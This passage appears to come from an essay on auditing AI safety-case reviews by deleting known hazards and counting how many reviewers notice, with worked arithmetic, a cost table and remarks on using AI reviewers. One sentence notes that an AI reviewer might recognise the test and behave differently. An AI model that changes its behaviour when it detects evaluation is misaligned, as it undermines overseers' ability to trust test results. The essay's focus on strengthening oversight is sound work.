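A company could measure how well its reviewers notice omissions by deleting known hazards from a safety case before they read it. Software engineers have used a similar technique, error seeding, since the 1970s. They add faults to a program and count how many the testers find. If the testers find 40 real faults and 16 of the 20 planted ones, they have probably found 80% of the real faults too, which implies that 10 of 50 remain. Airports insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to check that screeners are paying attention. Medical journals have sent reviewers papers with planted errors, and the reviewers typically missed most of them.

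These examples involve visible errors. A deleted hazard is harder to notice, so success at finding planted errors may not carry over to omissions, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose a company deletes five hazards from its safety case, and reviewers notice two of them along with six real omissions. If reviewers are equally good at noticing both kinds, they have found 40% of the real omissions, so there are about 15 in total and nine remain. The true number is probably higher, because the company could delete only hazards that somebody already knew about.

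Such a test should also record the reviewers' confidence. The company could give half of the reviewers the coding agent's full table and the other half a version with the row on hidden instructions and every other mention of that hazard removed. Both groups would be assessing the same agent, but the second would have less evidence that it is safe. If the second group gives a lower estimate of the total risk, the reviewers are neglecting the omitted hazard.

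A reviewer can find a missing hazard and still be too confident that an agent is safe. For example, the reviewer might name the hazard, assume that the company will deal with it, and approve the agent with an estimate of 0.4%. Another reviewer who fails to name the hazard but makes a large allowance for omissions has reached a sound judgment. Scoring reviewers by the number of omissions they find would favor the first reviewer over the second.

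The test has practical drawbacks. Reviewers who expect planted omissions will search harder than usual, which is good for safety but means the results overstate how many omissions they normally find. They may also stop searching once they find one. The company must restore the missing rows before anyone makes a real decision. The test would also need many trials. If reviewers noticed two of ten planted omissions, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would be about 3% to 56%.

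AI reviewers would make the test much easier to repeat. If each review took 24 minutes, Anthropic could run 100 reviews of drafts with different incidents removed in 40 hours, or far less in parallel. The results would apply only to the model used, which might also recognise the test and behave differently.

### Cost and evidence

| Procedure | Cost | Evidence that it finds faults | Evidence that it corrects confidence |
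|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review with its own pathways and counter-cases | About four person-months in the DeepMind example | One review, with no comparison group | None |
| Searching for defeaters and removing them | Grows with the number of doubts | Reports from practitioners | None, and experts disagree about how confidence should change |
| Personal Understanding Statement | Not reported | Two trial scenarios | None |
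| AI review with internal access | 24 minutes, plus the risk of sharing secrets | Three criticisms that Anthropic accepted | None |
| Planted omissions | Altered documents and many reviews | Precedents in software, airports and journals | Would measure it directly, but no published trial on safety cases appears to exist |

The part of the DeepMind review that takes the least time is also the easiest to copy. The warfarin team in London identified 61 risks in a two-hour session with five people. The coding agent's owners could hold a similar session before showing reviewers the hazard table. This would give them a second list to compare with their own, whatever its effect on anyone's confidence.

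A full outside review makes more sense when an error could be catastrophic. Four person-months is a small expense for a company that trains frontier models, but three months is a long time between finishing a model and releasing it. Reviewers could save time by starting on the pathways while the developer is still testing, since that work requires a description of the system and its users, not the test results.
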